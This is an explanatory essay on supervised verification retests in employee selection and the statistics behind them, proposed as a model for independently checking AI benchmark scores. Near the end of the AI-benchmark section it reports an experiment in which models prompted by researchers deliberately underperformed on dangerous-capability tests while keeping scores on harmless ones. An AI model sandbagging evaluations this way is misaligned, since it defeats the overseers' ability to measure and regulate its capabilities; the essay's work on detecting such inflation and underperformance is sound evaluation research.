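# Proctored verification retests as a check on AI capability and alignment evaluations

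## Unsupervised tests and the supervised retest

Employers that hire many people often have applicants take unsupervised tests online at home. These unproctored tests are cheap and quick, but easy to cheat on. Some employers therefore retest the applicants who pass, this time under supervision, and compare the two scores. This second test is called a verification retest. Many published AI capability and safety scores have a similar problem because they come from tests run by the model's own developer. A retest by an independent party could serve as the same kind of check.

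*Cheating on Unproctored Internet Test Applications* (Aguado, Vidal and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple form of the procedure, which a Spanish company used when recruiting in 2012 and 2013. First, 3,486 candidates took a 30-item test of English grammar online. Each item was a sentence with a gap and four ways to fill it, and the software chose each new item according to how well the candidate had done so far. The 954 people who passed then answered ten more items under supervision. These were items from the same bank that the candidate had not yet seen, so they worked as a parallel form, meaning different questions that measure the same thing at the same difficulty. The supervised test began at the level implied by the online score, so anyone who had needed help to reach that level faced questions that were too hard from the start.

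Candidates whose second score fell too far below their first received a flag, which was a reason for further testing but not proof of cheating. They answered another 20 items, and their 30 supervised answers replaced the online result. Everyone else kept the online score. The company did not decide to retest until the online phase was under way, so nobody taking the first test knew that a second might follow.

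### Why employers stopped supervising

The main reason for unsupervised testing was the volume of applications. The consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble received 25,000 applications in 1999 and more than 500,000 in 2007, according to *Unproctored Internet Testing Issues and an Applied Example* (McCloy, 2008), a talk about the online test that the company built in response. Supervised testing on that scale requires rooms, proctors and travel. With the online test, Procter & Gamble expected to give about 10,000 fewer supervised paper tests in Japan alone in 2008. Before it could make these savings, the company needed four years of work, a budget of several million dollars and trial data from more than 150,000 candidates. Applicants also liked the change, provided that they had more freedom to choose when to take the test and got an answer sooner.

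The US armed forces had a similar motive for PiCAT, the at-home version of their entrance test, the ASVAB. The Air Force Accessions Center's *New ASVAB pretest available for applicants* gave an expected saving on testing staff as one reason for it, since fewer people with little chance of passing would go to the test centres. An official quoted in the notice conceded that there was no way to know whether an applicant had help at home.

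Unsupervised testing was common by the early 2010s. *Online psychological testing* (Macqueen, Howe and Power, 2018), a guide for Australian psychologists, cites a 2011 survey of 463 human-resources professionals in which 83% let candidates complete tests remotely. The respondents' companies all worked with one test publisher, so the figure may be higher than for employers in general. Aguado and colleagues cite a 2015 global survey which found that 40% of the companies with computerised tests used only unproctored ones, so those companies had no supervised scores to compare with the unsupervised ones.

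The International Test Commission and Association of Test Publishers' *Guidelines for Technology-Based Assessment* (2022) list seven kinds of cheating. Three matter most for a test taken alone on a computer: the candidate sees the questions beforehand, gets help during the test, or has somebody else sit it. All three produce score inflation, the part of a score that does not reflect the ability the test is meant to measure.

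Outside help, leaked questions and substitute test-takers each need a different remedy. A proctor keeps helpers out of the room, but leaked questions remain a problem if the retest reuses them. New questions fix the leak, but a substitute will answer them just as well as he answered the first set, and only an identity check stops him. A retest that omits any of these three measures can confirm an inflated score.

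Leaks are the hardest to contain, because one leak can help every later applicant. Tippins and colleagues, whose 2006 paper on unproctored testing shaped much of the later debate, warned that an internet test with the same items for everyone "is asking to be compromised" (quoted in McCloy). They recommended drawing the items from a large pool. Procter & Gamble went further and built parallel pools that it could swap.

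People disagree about whether all this effort is worthwhile. NeoAcademic's *Even If Job Applicants Cheat, Online Testing May Still Increase Job Performance* (2012) explains that when people cheat, employers hire some who are worse at the job than their scores suggest, though testing online may still be beneficial. Some practitioners even hold that a few bad hires cost less than testing every individual accurately. Pearlman, a critic whom McCloy cites, replies that if cheating damages the test's validity, the employer ends up with a shorter list of applicants but not a better one. Settling the dispute requires data on how much cheating there is and how much it changes scores.

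### Two ways to arrange the retest

An employer can give a full supervised test to everyone who passes online. Procter & Gamble followed its online screen with paper-and-pencil tests of cognitive ability and three structured interviews. The employer then bases the hiring decision on the supervised results and uses the online score only to decide who advances. An applicant who cheats online gains little beyond a place in the next round, although they may take that place from an honest applicant who scored just below the cutoff.

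A short supervised retest, extended only when the scores disagree, requires less supervised testing. If the applicant's answers fit the first score, that score stands. If they do not, the applicant takes a longer version or a further supervised exam. This is one of three ways of combining unproctored and proctored tests that Tippins and colleagues described, and Aguado and colleagues report that it is the most common way of confirming online scores. The Spanish company's ten items plus twenty followed this pattern.

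PiCAT also relies on the short form. ASVAB's *What to Expect* explains that PiCAT's individual subtests have no time limits. The score can become the official one if the applicant passes a supervised verification test within 45 days. That test generally takes 25 to 30 minutes, according to the official ASVAB site. It yields no score of its own and only determines whether the home result counts.

The short version keeps most of the savings from unproctored testing, but ten questions measure ability only roughly and an honest applicant can do badly on them, which is the reason for the extension. McCloy lists further drawbacks. A mismatch between scores suggests cheating but doesn't prove it, so any conversation with the applicant is delicate. Most of the methods also require equivalent tests or large pools of items whose difficulty the employer already knows. Pearlman objects that a retest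 adds time and cost and shows applicants that the employer doesn't trust its own online test.

Professional bodies still favour supervised retests. The International Test Commission advised in its guidelines on computer-based tests that anyone who reaches a qualifying score without supervision in a moderate- or high-stakes setting should have to confirm it under supervision. The International Test Commission and Association of Test Publishers repeated the advice in their 2022 guidelines, describing the retest as a way to check that the candidate did not cheat on the first test. They issued version 1.1 in July 2025 (Huseyn, 2026, *Making sense of the updated technology based assessment guidelines*), but the advice described here comes from the 2022 edition.

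The 2022 guidelines recommend describing detection measures to test takers at least in general terms, and Macqueen and colleagues tell psychologists to inform applicants that a supervised retest is highly likely. A warning may put people off cheating, which is more useful to an employer than catching them later. But researchers learn little from warned applicants' scores about what people do when they expect no check, and the Spanish data are useful because nobody had warned the applicants. The two aims conflict less than they seem to, since an employer can announce that a retest may come and still keep its date and questions secret.

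### AI benchmarks as unproctored tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks might be several hundred science questions with correct answers, or programming problems with automatic checks on the code. Software called a harness presents the tasks to the model, sets its tools and limits, and records and marks its answers. Many benchmarks are public, including the answers, so that anyone can repeat the test. Developers usually run several benchmarks on a new model themselves and publish the scores when they announce its release.

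Developers test their own models without supervision, even though money and regulation depend on the scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies of benchmarking and found that benchmarks are deeply embedded in corporate marketing, where they help attract customers and investors. The European Union's AI Act also relies on benchmarks to decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

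The counterpart of leaked questions is contamination, the presence of test items or close equivalents in a model's training data. It can happen without bad intent, because developers train language models on vast quantities of text, much of it from the web, and that text can include public benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor showed the effect in 2023 using problems from Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests. OpenAI's GPT-4 regularly solved problems rated easy by the site if they were published before 5 September 2021, but none of those published later. Splitting the problems by date was in effect a retest on a parallel form, though the test was small and GPT-4 is long obsolete. Outsiders can seldom judge the risk of contamination from what developers disclose. In an October 2024 study cited by Eriksson and colleagues, only 9 of 30 models came with a report on the overlap between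 training and test data.

Developers can also get a high score by running a test repeatedly and reporting the best result. A model's answers vary from run to run, and small changes to the wording or format of the prompt can shift the score. If the score varies by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs will be, on average, about three points above the model's true mean, even if every run was conducted within the rules. Readers often cannot tell whether a reported score is from the best run or a typical one. Reuel and colleagues examined 24 prominent language-model benchmarks and found that no more than ten had repeated evaluations or reported statistical significance, and only four supplied scripts to reproduce the results.

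The parts of a supervised hiring test carry over to AI as follows.

| Hiring test | AI test | What it does at the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Model, with its settings and tools | Supplies the performance that the score describes |
| Proctor | Independent evaluator who controls items, environment and scoring | Keeps out forbidden help and selective reporting |
| Parallel form | Fresh items of equal difficulty that the developer has never had | Removes the advantage of having seen the questions |
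| Identity check | Model-version check | Confirms that this is the model behind the first score |

Identity, the last row, is harder to verify for a model than for a human candidate, who can show a passport. A developer can retrain a model, rewrite its standing instructions or change how long it works on each question without changing the model's name, and any of these changes may affect the score. An evaluator who reaches the model over the internet sees only its answers and has to take the developer's word for what produced them.

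In other ways a model is easier to test than a person. An employer gets one sitting per applicant and can't be sure that a bad night's sleep didn't affect the score. A developer can copy a model and run it as often as the budget allows, so an evaluator can give it the old and new questions a hundred times each in one afternoon. This averages out chance variation between runs, but the result still depends on which questions happened to be chosen for the new set, so the evaluator still needs plenty of them.

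People and models also differ in what they carry over from one test to the next. People tend to do better on a test after taking a similar one, and this practice effect can hide some inflation in the first score by raising the second. A model carries nothing over between runs unless the harness stores notes for it or the developer trains it on records of the first sitting. If the developer does train on those records, every later copy of the model will have seen the questions. A retest that passes through the developer's own servers can therefore make its questions unfit for reuse after one sitting.

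The analogy with hiring is weakest when it comes to the developer. A job applicant who cheats is also the person who takes the test and gets the job, whereas a model is prepared for its test by a company that has its own interests and often chose the test. A developer that wants to avoid regulation may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, and deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is technically feasible. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted models including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the models complied while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. The instruction came from the researchers, so the experiment doesn't show whether any developer has done this. The Spanish company looked only for scores that fell at the retest, but an evaluator of AI models also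 has to look for scores that rise.

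## What a gap between two scores can show

Two scores from the same person rarely match, even if the person is honest and the tests are equally hard. Before an employer can conclude anything from a lower retest score, it has to know how large a drop could occur by chance alone. In 2010, Guo and Drasgow proposed a way to calculate this for unproctored internet tests, and the Spanish company used a variant of their method.

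### The Z-test

An adaptive test gives different people different questions, so counting right answers would be unfair. Test designers instead use item response theory, which relates the chance of a right answer to the person's ability and the item's difficulty. Sinharay (2019), in *Documentation for the ScoreDiff R Function*, gives a common version in which the chance is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

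Here θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the item separates high-ability people from low-ability ones. Someone whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. The Spanish company's English test used a version with an extra term for lucky guesses. The software estimates a person's ability as the value of θ that makes their answers most probable. On the usual scale, 0 is average and one unit is about one standard deviation.

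Each estimate has a standard error, which is roughly how far it tends to lie from the true ability. The error shrinks as the person answers more items, especially items near their level, because answers to items that are far too easy or too hard add little information. Ten well-matched items with a = 1 give a standard error of about 0.63, and thirty give about 0.37.

The test follows from these errors. Each estimate equals the ability behind the answers plus an error. If the candidate was honest both times, the ability is the same and cancels out when the employer subtracts one estimate from the other, which leaves only the difference between the two errors. The errors are independent because the candidate answered different items, and the variances of independent errors add up. Dividing the gap by the square root of this sum therefore shows how large it is compared with the gaps that chance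 produces:

Z = (θᵤ − θᵥ) / √(SEᵤ² + SEᵥ²)

Here u is the unproctored estimate and v is the verification estimate. For honest candidates, Z approximately follows the standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 2.32 only about 1% of the time. An AI evaluator who looks for rises as well as falls has to split the 1% between the two directions, which raises the threshold to 2.58.

The candidates whom the Spanish company flagged averaged 1.81 online and −0.24 on the ten supervised items, a gap of 2.05. In Aguado and colleagues' simulation of the procedure, honest test takers with an ability of 2 had average standard errors of 0.21 online and 0.61 on the retest. With these errors, the denominator is √(0.21² + 0.61²), or about 0.65, and Z is about 3.2, well above the threshold. This example combines real scores with simulated errors, and a high Z is unsurprising for candidates who had already been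 flagged.

Nearly 90% of the variance in this example comes from the ten-item retest, so a longer online test would help little. Tripling the retest to thirty items would reduce the combined error to about 0.41 and lower the smallest gap that would be flagged from 1.5 units to 0.95.

Short tests also measure ability imprecisely when someone gets nearly everything right or wrong, because the answers then fit almost any extreme ability and the standard error becomes very large. Aguado and colleagues therefore capped the standard error at 1. Without the cap, the average retest error at ability 2 was 0.99 rather than 0.61. With an error of 0.99, the same gap of 2.05 gives a Z of only 2.0, which is too low to be flagged.

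The cap greatly improved the test's power, the share of inflated scores that it flags. Aguado and colleagues simulated 1,000 cheats for each of ten combinations of true and faked ability. The uncapped test caught more than half of them in only one combination. The capped test caught 65% to 89% of those who had inflated their scores by two units or more, except in one group of very weak candidates, where it caught 42%. It caught only 13% to 60% of those who had gained one unit. Its false positive rate ranged from 0.2% to 2.9% and was highest among weak candidates, who would seldom pass the online screen anyway.

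### Comparing the answers directly

The likelihood ratio test compares how well a candidate's answers fit a single ability with how well they fit two, one for the online answers and one for the supervised answers. Two abilities always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures the improvement, and a large improvement suggests that one ability can't explain all the answers. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, where log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed answers.

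Suppose a candidate gets 24 of 30 items right online and 3 of 10 right under supervision, and assume for simplicity that all the items are equally hard. A single ability implies a success rate of 27 in 40, or 67.5%, in both settings. Two abilities allow rates of 80% online and 30% under supervision, which makes the observed answers about 60 times as probable. The statistic is twice the natural logarithm of that ratio, or about 8.2.

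A large value can come from a rise or a fall, so the signed version takes the square root and makes it positive if the online performance was better and negative if it was worse. The employer can compare the result, here about 2.9, with the same threshold of 2.32. A modified signed version corrects for short tests, for which the normal distribution is a less accurate approximation.

Guo and Drasgow found the Z-test better than the likelihood ratio test, but Sanz, Luzardo and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Cheating Methods on Unproctored Internet Tests*, note that Guo and Drasgow used an unusual form of the likelihood ratio test. Sanz and colleagues compared the standard form, its modified signed version and the capped Z-test on 91,000 simulated candidates for an English listening test, with 20 items online and ten at the retest. Both likelihood ratio tests did slightly better than the Z-test.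 On average, the standard form caught 2.1 percentage points more cheats and the modified version 2.6 points more, while all three tests had average false positive rates between 1.0% and 1.4%. Sanz and colleagues recommend the modified version. Sinharay restricts that version to models without a guessing term, and the listening test's model has one, so the recommendation is based on the simulation rather than a proof.

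The choice of items mattered far more than the choice of statistic. The listening test had few hard questions. The Z-test caught 46% of candidates of ability 0 who had faked an ability of 1, but only 20% of candidates of ability 1 who had faked an ability of 2. Switching to the likelihood ratio test raised the detection rate for the stronger group to 27%. To separate strong candidates from very strong ones, a retest needs questions that only the very strong can answer. An AI retest has the same weakness if the model gets nearly every item right.

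A retest can also be sequential, which means the software updates the likelihood ratio after every answer and ends the test when the ratio crosses an upper or lower limit. If an honest candidate would get 80% of the retest items right and a cheat 50%, each right answer multiplies the ratio in favour of cheating by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. For a 1% false positive rate and 80% power, the standard limits are 80 and about 0.2. Four right answers at the start bring the ratio down to 0.15 and clear the candidate, while five wrong answers at the start bring it up to 98 and produce a flag.

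Makransky and Glas developed a sequential retest that has a maximum length and can stop early when further answers are unlikely to change the verdict. In their simulations, it was almost four times shorter than a fixed-length retest with the same power, according to the abstract in Business and Management INK's *Unproctored Internet Test Verification* (2011). A shorter retest would also help AI evaluators, since every fresh item shown to a model may be unfit for reuse. However, testers who use sequential tests must decide beforehand how much score inflation to look for, and they may miss candidates who cheated only a little.

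### From a gap to a decision

A Z of 3.2 means that honest candidates seldom show such a large gap, but it doesn't give the probability that this candidate did better online than under supervision. Sinharay and Johnson (2021), in *The Use of the Posterior Probability in Score Differencing*, suggest calculating that probability directly. The tester starts with a prior, which states how likely various abilities are before any answers are seen, and updates it with the answers to both tests. This gives the posterior probability that the candidate performed better on one set of items than on the other. In their simulations, the method performed satisfactorily compared with several existing ones.

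The prior can matter a lot when the retest is short. In the example above, a tester who starts with no view about the size of the gap would put the probability of a better online performance at about 99.9%. A tester who expects gaps in true performance to be small, with a standard deviation of half a unit, would shrink the estimated gap from 2.05 to 0.77 and put the probability at about 97%. Neither figure is the probability of cheating, because an honest person can also perform better at home.

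The employer still has to choose how high a probability justifies a flag. *Application of Bayesian Decision Theory in Detecting Test Fraud* (Sinharay and Johnson, 2025) derives a simple decision rule for this, based on a posterior probability. Rules of this kind weigh the harm of a false flag against the harm of a missed cheat. If those harms are F and M, the employer does best to flag anyone whose probability of cheating exceeds F / (F + M). The threshold is 10% when a miss is nine times as harmful as a false flag, and 90% when the reverse is true.

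The right threshold therefore depends on what happens after a flag. In the Spanish procedure, a flagged candidate only had to answer another 20 items, and Aguado and colleagues argue that hiring an unsuitable person costs far more than the extra testing. If a flag meant rejection, the employer would need much stronger evidence.

Similar reasoning applies to leaked questions, where a false alarm means replacing a good question. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019) suggests that high-stakes tests should first keep the risk of missing a leaked question below a limit such as 1%, and then try to avoid removing good ones.

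### Gaps without cheating

All these methods test whether performance differed, but none identifies why. Sinharay illustrates his software with a personality questionnaire, comparing each person's answers on the first eight items with those on the other eight. The difference was significant at the 5% level for two of the first three people, even though no items had leaked and supervision had not changed.

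Regression to the mean is the most predictable innocent cause of a fall in scores. High scorers tend to be both able and lucky, and their luck doesn't carry over to the next test. The size of the effect depends on the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If someone scores 1.5 standard deviations above average on a test with a reliability of 0.8, their expected score on a parallel form is 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2, standard deviations above average. An honest candidate's score should therefore fall by 0.3 standard deviations on average.

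This interferes with the Z-test because only high scorers get a retest. If both tests have a reliability of 0.8, the gaps between honest test takers' two scores have a standard deviation of about 0.63 in the whole population, and 1% of them exceed a threshold of 1.47. But among honest test takers who scored 1.5 online, the gaps average about 0.3 instead of zero, and about 2.6% exceed the threshold. The simulations by Aguado and colleagues don't include this effect, because all their honest test takers took the retest regardless of their online score. An employer can correct for it by comparing the retest score with the expected score of 1.2, which raises the threshold to a gap of about 1.7 between the two test scores.

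Regression to the mean is smaller when the online test is more reliable. In the Spanish programme, the spread of the online scores and a standard error of 0.21 imply a reliability of about 0.93, so regression would account for only about 0.06 of the flagged candidates' average fall of 2.05. The effect can be much larger for AI models if a developer tries many versions or settings and publishes the best result.

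Short adaptive tests can also produce a gap without any cheating, because their estimates tend to exaggerate extreme abilities. In the same simulations, honest people with an ability of −2 averaged −2.14 online and −2.39 at the retest, while those with an ability of 2 averaged 2.01 online and 2.35 at the retest. The same upward error could raise a high-ability cheater's retest score and hide part of the inflation in their online score.

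Practice effects also hide inflation. Suppose outside help raised a candidate's online score by one unit, and taking the online test improves their supervised score by a quarter of a unit. The expected gap is then 0.75 instead of 1. With the combined error of 0.41 from the thirty-item retest, the chance of a flag falls from about 55% to 31%. The quarter-unit gain is an assumption, and measured practice effects vary between tests.

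Practice and regression can also cancel each other out. If honest candidates lose an average of 0.3 through regression and gain 0.3 from practice, their average score doesn't change. If they gain more than 0.3 from practice, some candidates can cheat and the average gap can still be zero. An employer therefore can't conclude from similar averages that nobody cheated.

Aguado and colleagues list other possible causes of a gap, including anxiety, motivation and distractions. These can raise or lower the retest score, since a supervised room may make one person nervous but give another a quieter place to work than home. When the tests are months apart, the person's ability may also have changed, particularly in a skill such as English.

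### How many flags are correct

The false positive rate is the share of honest candidates who get flagged. Employers often want to know instead what share of flagged candidates cheated. That depends on the base rate, the share of all retested candidates who cheated.

If 10% of 1,000 candidates cheated, a retest with 65% power and a 1% false positive rate flags 65 of the 100 cheaters and nine of the 900 honest candidates, so about 88% of the flags are correct. If only 1% cheated, the same retest with the same threshold flags six or seven of the ten cheaters and about ten of the 990 honest candidates, so only about 40% of the flags are correct.

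The table repeats this calculation for other error rates. The 2.6% false positive rate comes from the regression example. The 5% threshold comes from a second simulation by Aguado and colleagues, who found a power of at least 75% in almost all conditions. The last row uses a different method, which McLeod designed to catch people who have seen some of the questions beforehand. It starts with a prior probability of cheating and updates it after each answer. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?*, a study of leaked exam questions, reports that McLeod's method caught 80% of such people at a false positive rate of 3% when 15 of the test's 28 items had leaked.

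| Method | Power | False positive rate | Correct flags if 10% cheat | Correct flags if 1% cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retest, 1% threshold | 65% | 1% | 88% | 40% |
| Same, with regression to the mean | 65% | 2.6% | 74% | 20% |
| Retest, 5% threshold | 75% | 5% | 63% | 13% |
| McLeod's method | 80% | 3% | 75% | 21% |

When cheating is rare, a low false positive rate matters more than high power. If 1% of candidates cheat, the 5% threshold catches only one more cheat per 1,000 people than the 1% threshold, but it produces five times as many false flags. This may be acceptable if a flag leads only to more questions.

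Further testing can make a weak flag much stronger. If 40% of the flags are correct and everyone with a flag takes another test with the same error rates, about 98% of those who fail again will have cheated, assuming the errors in the two retests are independent. The Spanish extension was less informative because the company compared the longer retest with the same online score and counted the first ten supervised answers again. An honest candidate who had been very lucky online could therefore get a flag both times.

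Employers usually don't know the base rate of cheating. Fauss and Choi (2025), in *A Fairness-Promoting Detection Objective with Applications in AI-Assisted Test Security*, expect cheats to be a small minority on any reputable test. Human reviews of flagged cases provide some information about the rate. Fauss, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Selection Policies for Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detectors with Applications in Test Security*, describe a method that uses earlier reviews to choose whom to review next and keeps the workload manageable. Reviewers typically see only a fraction of the test takers, so the method has to learn about the rest indirectly.

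An average false positive rate can also hide large differences between groups. Fauss and Choi propose limiting the rate in each group separately. In their artificial example with three equally large groups, an ordinary likelihood ratio test wrongly flagged 4% of honest people in one group, 8% in another and 13% in the third. With a limit of 10%, the rates became 8%, 10% and 10%, and the share of cheats caught stayed at about 87%, but the average false positive rate rose from 8.5% to 9.5%.

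### Comparing an AI model's pass rates

AI benchmarks usually report a pass rate, the percentage of tasks that the model solved. The same reasoning applies, with the standard errors coming from the pass rates and the number of items:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Suppose a model solves 80% of 500 public items and 72% of 200 fresh ones. The gap is 8 percentage points with a standard error of about 3.6 points, so z is about 2.2. This is above the one-sided 5% threshold of 1.64 but just short of the 1% threshold of 2.32. As in the hiring example, most of the uncertainty comes from the shorter test.

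The n in the formula is the number of different items, so running each item a hundred times doesn't increase it. If an evaluator treated 200 items with a hundred runs each as 20,000 independent results, and did the same for the public set, the same gap would give a z of about 22.

The calculation also assumes that the fresh items are as hard as the public ones. To check this, the evaluator can give both sets to models that can't have seen the public items, such as models whose training ended before those items were published. If these models also do worse on the fresh set, the fresh items are probably harder.

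Suppose the reference models fall by 3 points on average. The net gap is then 8 − 3 = 5 points, and dividing it by the same standard error gives a z of about 1.4, which is not significant even at the 5% level. This doesn't clear the model of suspicion, however, because the 95% confidence interval for the net gap runs from about −2 to 12 points.

This calculation treats the 3-point fall as exact, but the reference models' results are uncertain too. If there is only one reference model, and its results are independent of the tested model's and about as variable, the standard error rises from 3.6 to 5.2 points and z falls to about 1.0. Using more reference models makes the estimate of the fall more precise.

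In practice, the results are unlikely to be independent because all the models answer the same questions. If the fresh set contains several unusually hard items, every model is likely to do worse, and subtracting the reference models' drop in score removes some of this shared effect. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' gaps, the standard error returns to 3.6 points and z to 1.4. Using four such reference models would reduce the error to about 2.9 points and raise z to 1.7. To estimate the correlation, the evaluator needs each model's result on every item, not just its overall pass rate.

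The reference models should also be about as capable as the tested model. Clean models are often older and weaker, and the same increase in difficulty can lower their scores by a different amount. If the reference models drop from 50% to 47%, then under a simple item response model the same increase in difficulty would lower a score of 80% to 78%, a fall of only 2 points. The net gap would then be 6 points and z about 1.6, just short of the 5% threshold.

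Contamination of the reference models is a more serious problem because more data won't fix it. Suppose the reference models score 3 points lower on the fresh items, but only 1 point of that drop comes from the items being harder. The other 2 points come from the models having seen public items in training. The adjustment then removes 2 points of real inflation from the tested model's gap.

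## Records of retests in hiring programmes

Few employers have published their retest results, and many don't retest at all. In the 2015 global survey that Aguado and colleagues cite, 18.3% of respondents used verification tests, while 59.3% set strict time limits and 40% warned candidates about cheating. In the published records, the share of flagged candidates ranges from under 1% to about 14%. The programmes used different tests and thresholds, and some told candidates about the retest while at least one did not.

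### Flag rates close to chance

In *Two-step testing in employee selection*, Nye, Do and colleagues (2008) studied 856 job applicants from nine European countries. The applicants took a test of perceptual speed, which involves quick, simple comparisons, without supervision and then took a parallel version under supervision. After correcting for regression to the mean, the researchers found no evidence of cheating, and if anything the applicants did better under supervision. Schakel's *Online Computer-based Testing in Human Resource Management* (2012), a Dutch thesis that reviews earlier retests and adds a new one, reports that only four of the 856 had a suspiciously low second score.

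Only four of the 856 applicants crossed Schakel's threshold of 1.96 standard deviations, although chance alone should put about 2.5% of honest applicants, or 21, over it. Practice probably explains the shortfall. If honest applicants improved by about 0.6 of the gap's standard deviation, only 0.5% of them would cross the threshold. Glaze (2009), in *The Magnitude and Extent of Malfeasance on Unproctored Internet–Based Tests*, likewise found that a practice effect fitted retest differences on a speeded ability test better than cheating did. An improvement of that size would also keep some cheats below the threshold, so the low count doesn't prove that everyone was honest. However, a speeded test leaves little time to ask a friend for help, and Nye and colleagues endorse unproctored testing only for this type of test.

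Tests with more time for each question have also produced low rates of aberrant scores. Lievens and Burke (2011), in *Dealing with the threats inherent in unproctored Internet testing of cognitive ability*, examined a large British programme that tested numerical and verbal reasoning. Scherrer, Petry and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement*, report that the sample was about 3,500 applicants, most in their twenties, and that between 0.3% and 2.2% had aberrant scores. Lievens and Burke used the same method as Nye and colleagues, and if they also used the same threshold, all their rates were below the 2.5% expected by chance. They also found acceptable levels of item exposure and of overlap between candidates' tests, which limits the damage a leak could do.

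Kantrowitz and Dainis (2014), in *How secure are unproctored pre-employment tests?*, applied the Z-test to a cognitive test. Aguado and colleagues report that the Z-test flagged 6.4% of candidates at the 5% threshold and 1.8% at the 1% threshold. The sample was over 4,000 retests, according to *How often do people really cheat during online pre-employment tests?*, an article by the test vendor HR Avatar. In a sample of 4,000 honest people, the 1% threshold should produce about 40 flags and would rarely produce more than 55, but a rate of 1.8% means about 72. The excess is probably not due to chance, but it need not be due to cheating either. Regression to the mean can raise the false positive rate from 1% to 2.6%, as in the earlier example, which alone would produce 104 flags.

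Such rates are easier to interpret if the same people have also taken two supervised tests, because the gaps between those two scores show how much honest results vary. *Comparing Proctored and Unproctored Cognitive Ability Testing in High‐Stakes Personnel Selection* (Norrøne and Nordmo, 2025) used data from Norwegian Armed Forces candidates who took one set of tests at home and two sets under supervision. The abstract gives the sample as 537 candidates, although Scherrer and colleagues list it as 487. The home scores agreed with the supervised scores about as well as the supervised scores agreed with each other, and the home scores showed no inflation overall.

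Less than 1% of the Norwegian candidates had unusually high scores at home, and similar deviations appeared between the two supervised tests. Without the second supervised test, an employer might have attributed all these deviations to cheating. Home testing also lowered some scores, since 5% of candidates reported technical problems or interruptions. An applicant whose connection fails at home may never reach the retest, and a search for inflated scores won't reveal this unfairness.

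Wright, Meade and Gutierrez (2014), in *Using Invariance to Examine Cheating in Unproctored Ability Tests*, compared American applicants who took a speeded reasoning test under supervision with others who took the same test unsupervised, in two samples of 24,750 and 9,615 applicants. Nobody took the test both ways, so this was not a retest. According to Scherrer and colleagues, the unsupervised group scored higher in one sample and the supervised group in the other. In both samples, the higher-scoring group also finished sooner. The applicants were not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in ability.

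Wright and colleagues also checked whether particular items were easier without supervision, as they would be if their answers had leaked. Eight of the 30 items differed in difficulty between the two settings, but some were easier at home and others under supervision. The researchers concluded that the results did not fit widespread cheating. Such a comparison could easily miss a few cheats, because it relies on averages and has no second score for anyone.

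### A retest that candidates expected

Schakel's own data come from 425 people who applied to various Dutch organisations in the first half of 2011. They took an adaptive test at home, continuing series of figures and numbers and completing patterns in a grid. They could read on the preparation website that a verification test was possible. They answered 21 items under supervision an average of about 11 days later.

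The Z-test flagged 8.0% of the applicants at the 5% threshold and 4.5% at the 1% threshold. At the 1% threshold, chance would explain about four flags, but there were 19. Regression to the mean is unlikely to account for the other 15, because the average score of all 425 applicants didn't fall. But some of the 15 may have been unwell or distracted during the retest, and Schakel had no separate evidence of who had cheated.

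The company behind the test used its own rule, which flagged 15.1% and 9.4% of the same applicants at the same nominal thresholds. The rule allows for measurement error in the supervised score but treats the home score as exact. In ten ordinary cases that Schakel lists, the two scores have errors of about the same size. Ignoring one of two equal errors raises a 5% false positive rate to about 12%, and a 1% rate to 5%. Subtracting these higher rates leaves about 3% and 4% of applicants, close to the 3% and 3.5% left over from the Z-test. Most of the additional applicants flagged by the company's rule were therefore probably honest.

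This makes two higher rates from industry conferences hard to interpret. According to Schakel, Gibby reported in 2010 that 9.6% of applicants in an international programme had a large discrepancy between their scores. In the same year Burke, the co-author of the British study, reported aberrant scores for 8% to 11.7% of applicants, depending on the type of job. The rate was highest among recent graduates, which Burke plausibly attributed to their often knowing each other and applying to the same employers at the same time. The overall rates can't be compared with the Dutch 4.5% without knowing how each programme calculated its flags.

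Schakel also examined the sequence of right and wrong answers in the retest. The home score implies how likely the applicant is to answer each supervised item correctly, so the tester can keep a running total of how far the applicant falls short of that expectation. A string of unexpected errors pushes the total past a limit. Of the ten applicants with the largest gaps, five crossed the limit set at the 5% level.

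The sequences of right and wrong answers can suggest what to ask an applicant about. One person got only six of the 21 items right and missed six in a row, as well as several that someone with that home score would almost always answer correctly. Another missed three items at the start and then got seven in a row right, which Schakel thinks may have to do with the content of the items. But these sequences come from the same answers that produced the low scores, so they add little independent evidence of cheating.

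### A retest that nobody expected

The Spanish company flagged 132 of the 954 candidates it retested, or 13.84%, at the 1% threshold. Even the highest false positive rate in the simulations by Aguado and colleagues, 2.9%, would explain only about 28 of these flags. The other 822 candidates had almost the same average score both times, 1.21 online and 1.16 under supervision.

The flagged candidates' average rose from −0.24 on the ten supervised items to 0.32 once they had answered all 30. The short retest therefore exaggerated the fall from their online scores by about half a unit, partly because it began with an item too hard for these candidates. The company had also selected them because they did badly on those ten items, partly through bad luck.

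After 20 more items, 127 of the 132 flags (96%) remained. This figure counts the first ten answers again, so the 20 new answers are more informative. If all the items counted equally, the new ones alone would put the group's average ability at about 0.6, still 1.2 units below its online average. Candidates who had just been unlucky on the first ten items would have returned to roughly their online level, so bad luck can't explain most of the flags.

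Aguado and colleagues also analysed response times, which are not part of the Z-test. People generally take longer over items that are hard for them, so candidates with inflated scores should have been slow on a retest that started at their online level. Flagged candidates did take longer, by 5.78 seconds per item, than their online ability and the item's difficulty predicted. A typical answer took about 20 seconds. When the prediction used ability estimated from the supervised answers instead, the difference shrank to 0.64 seconds and was no longer significant.

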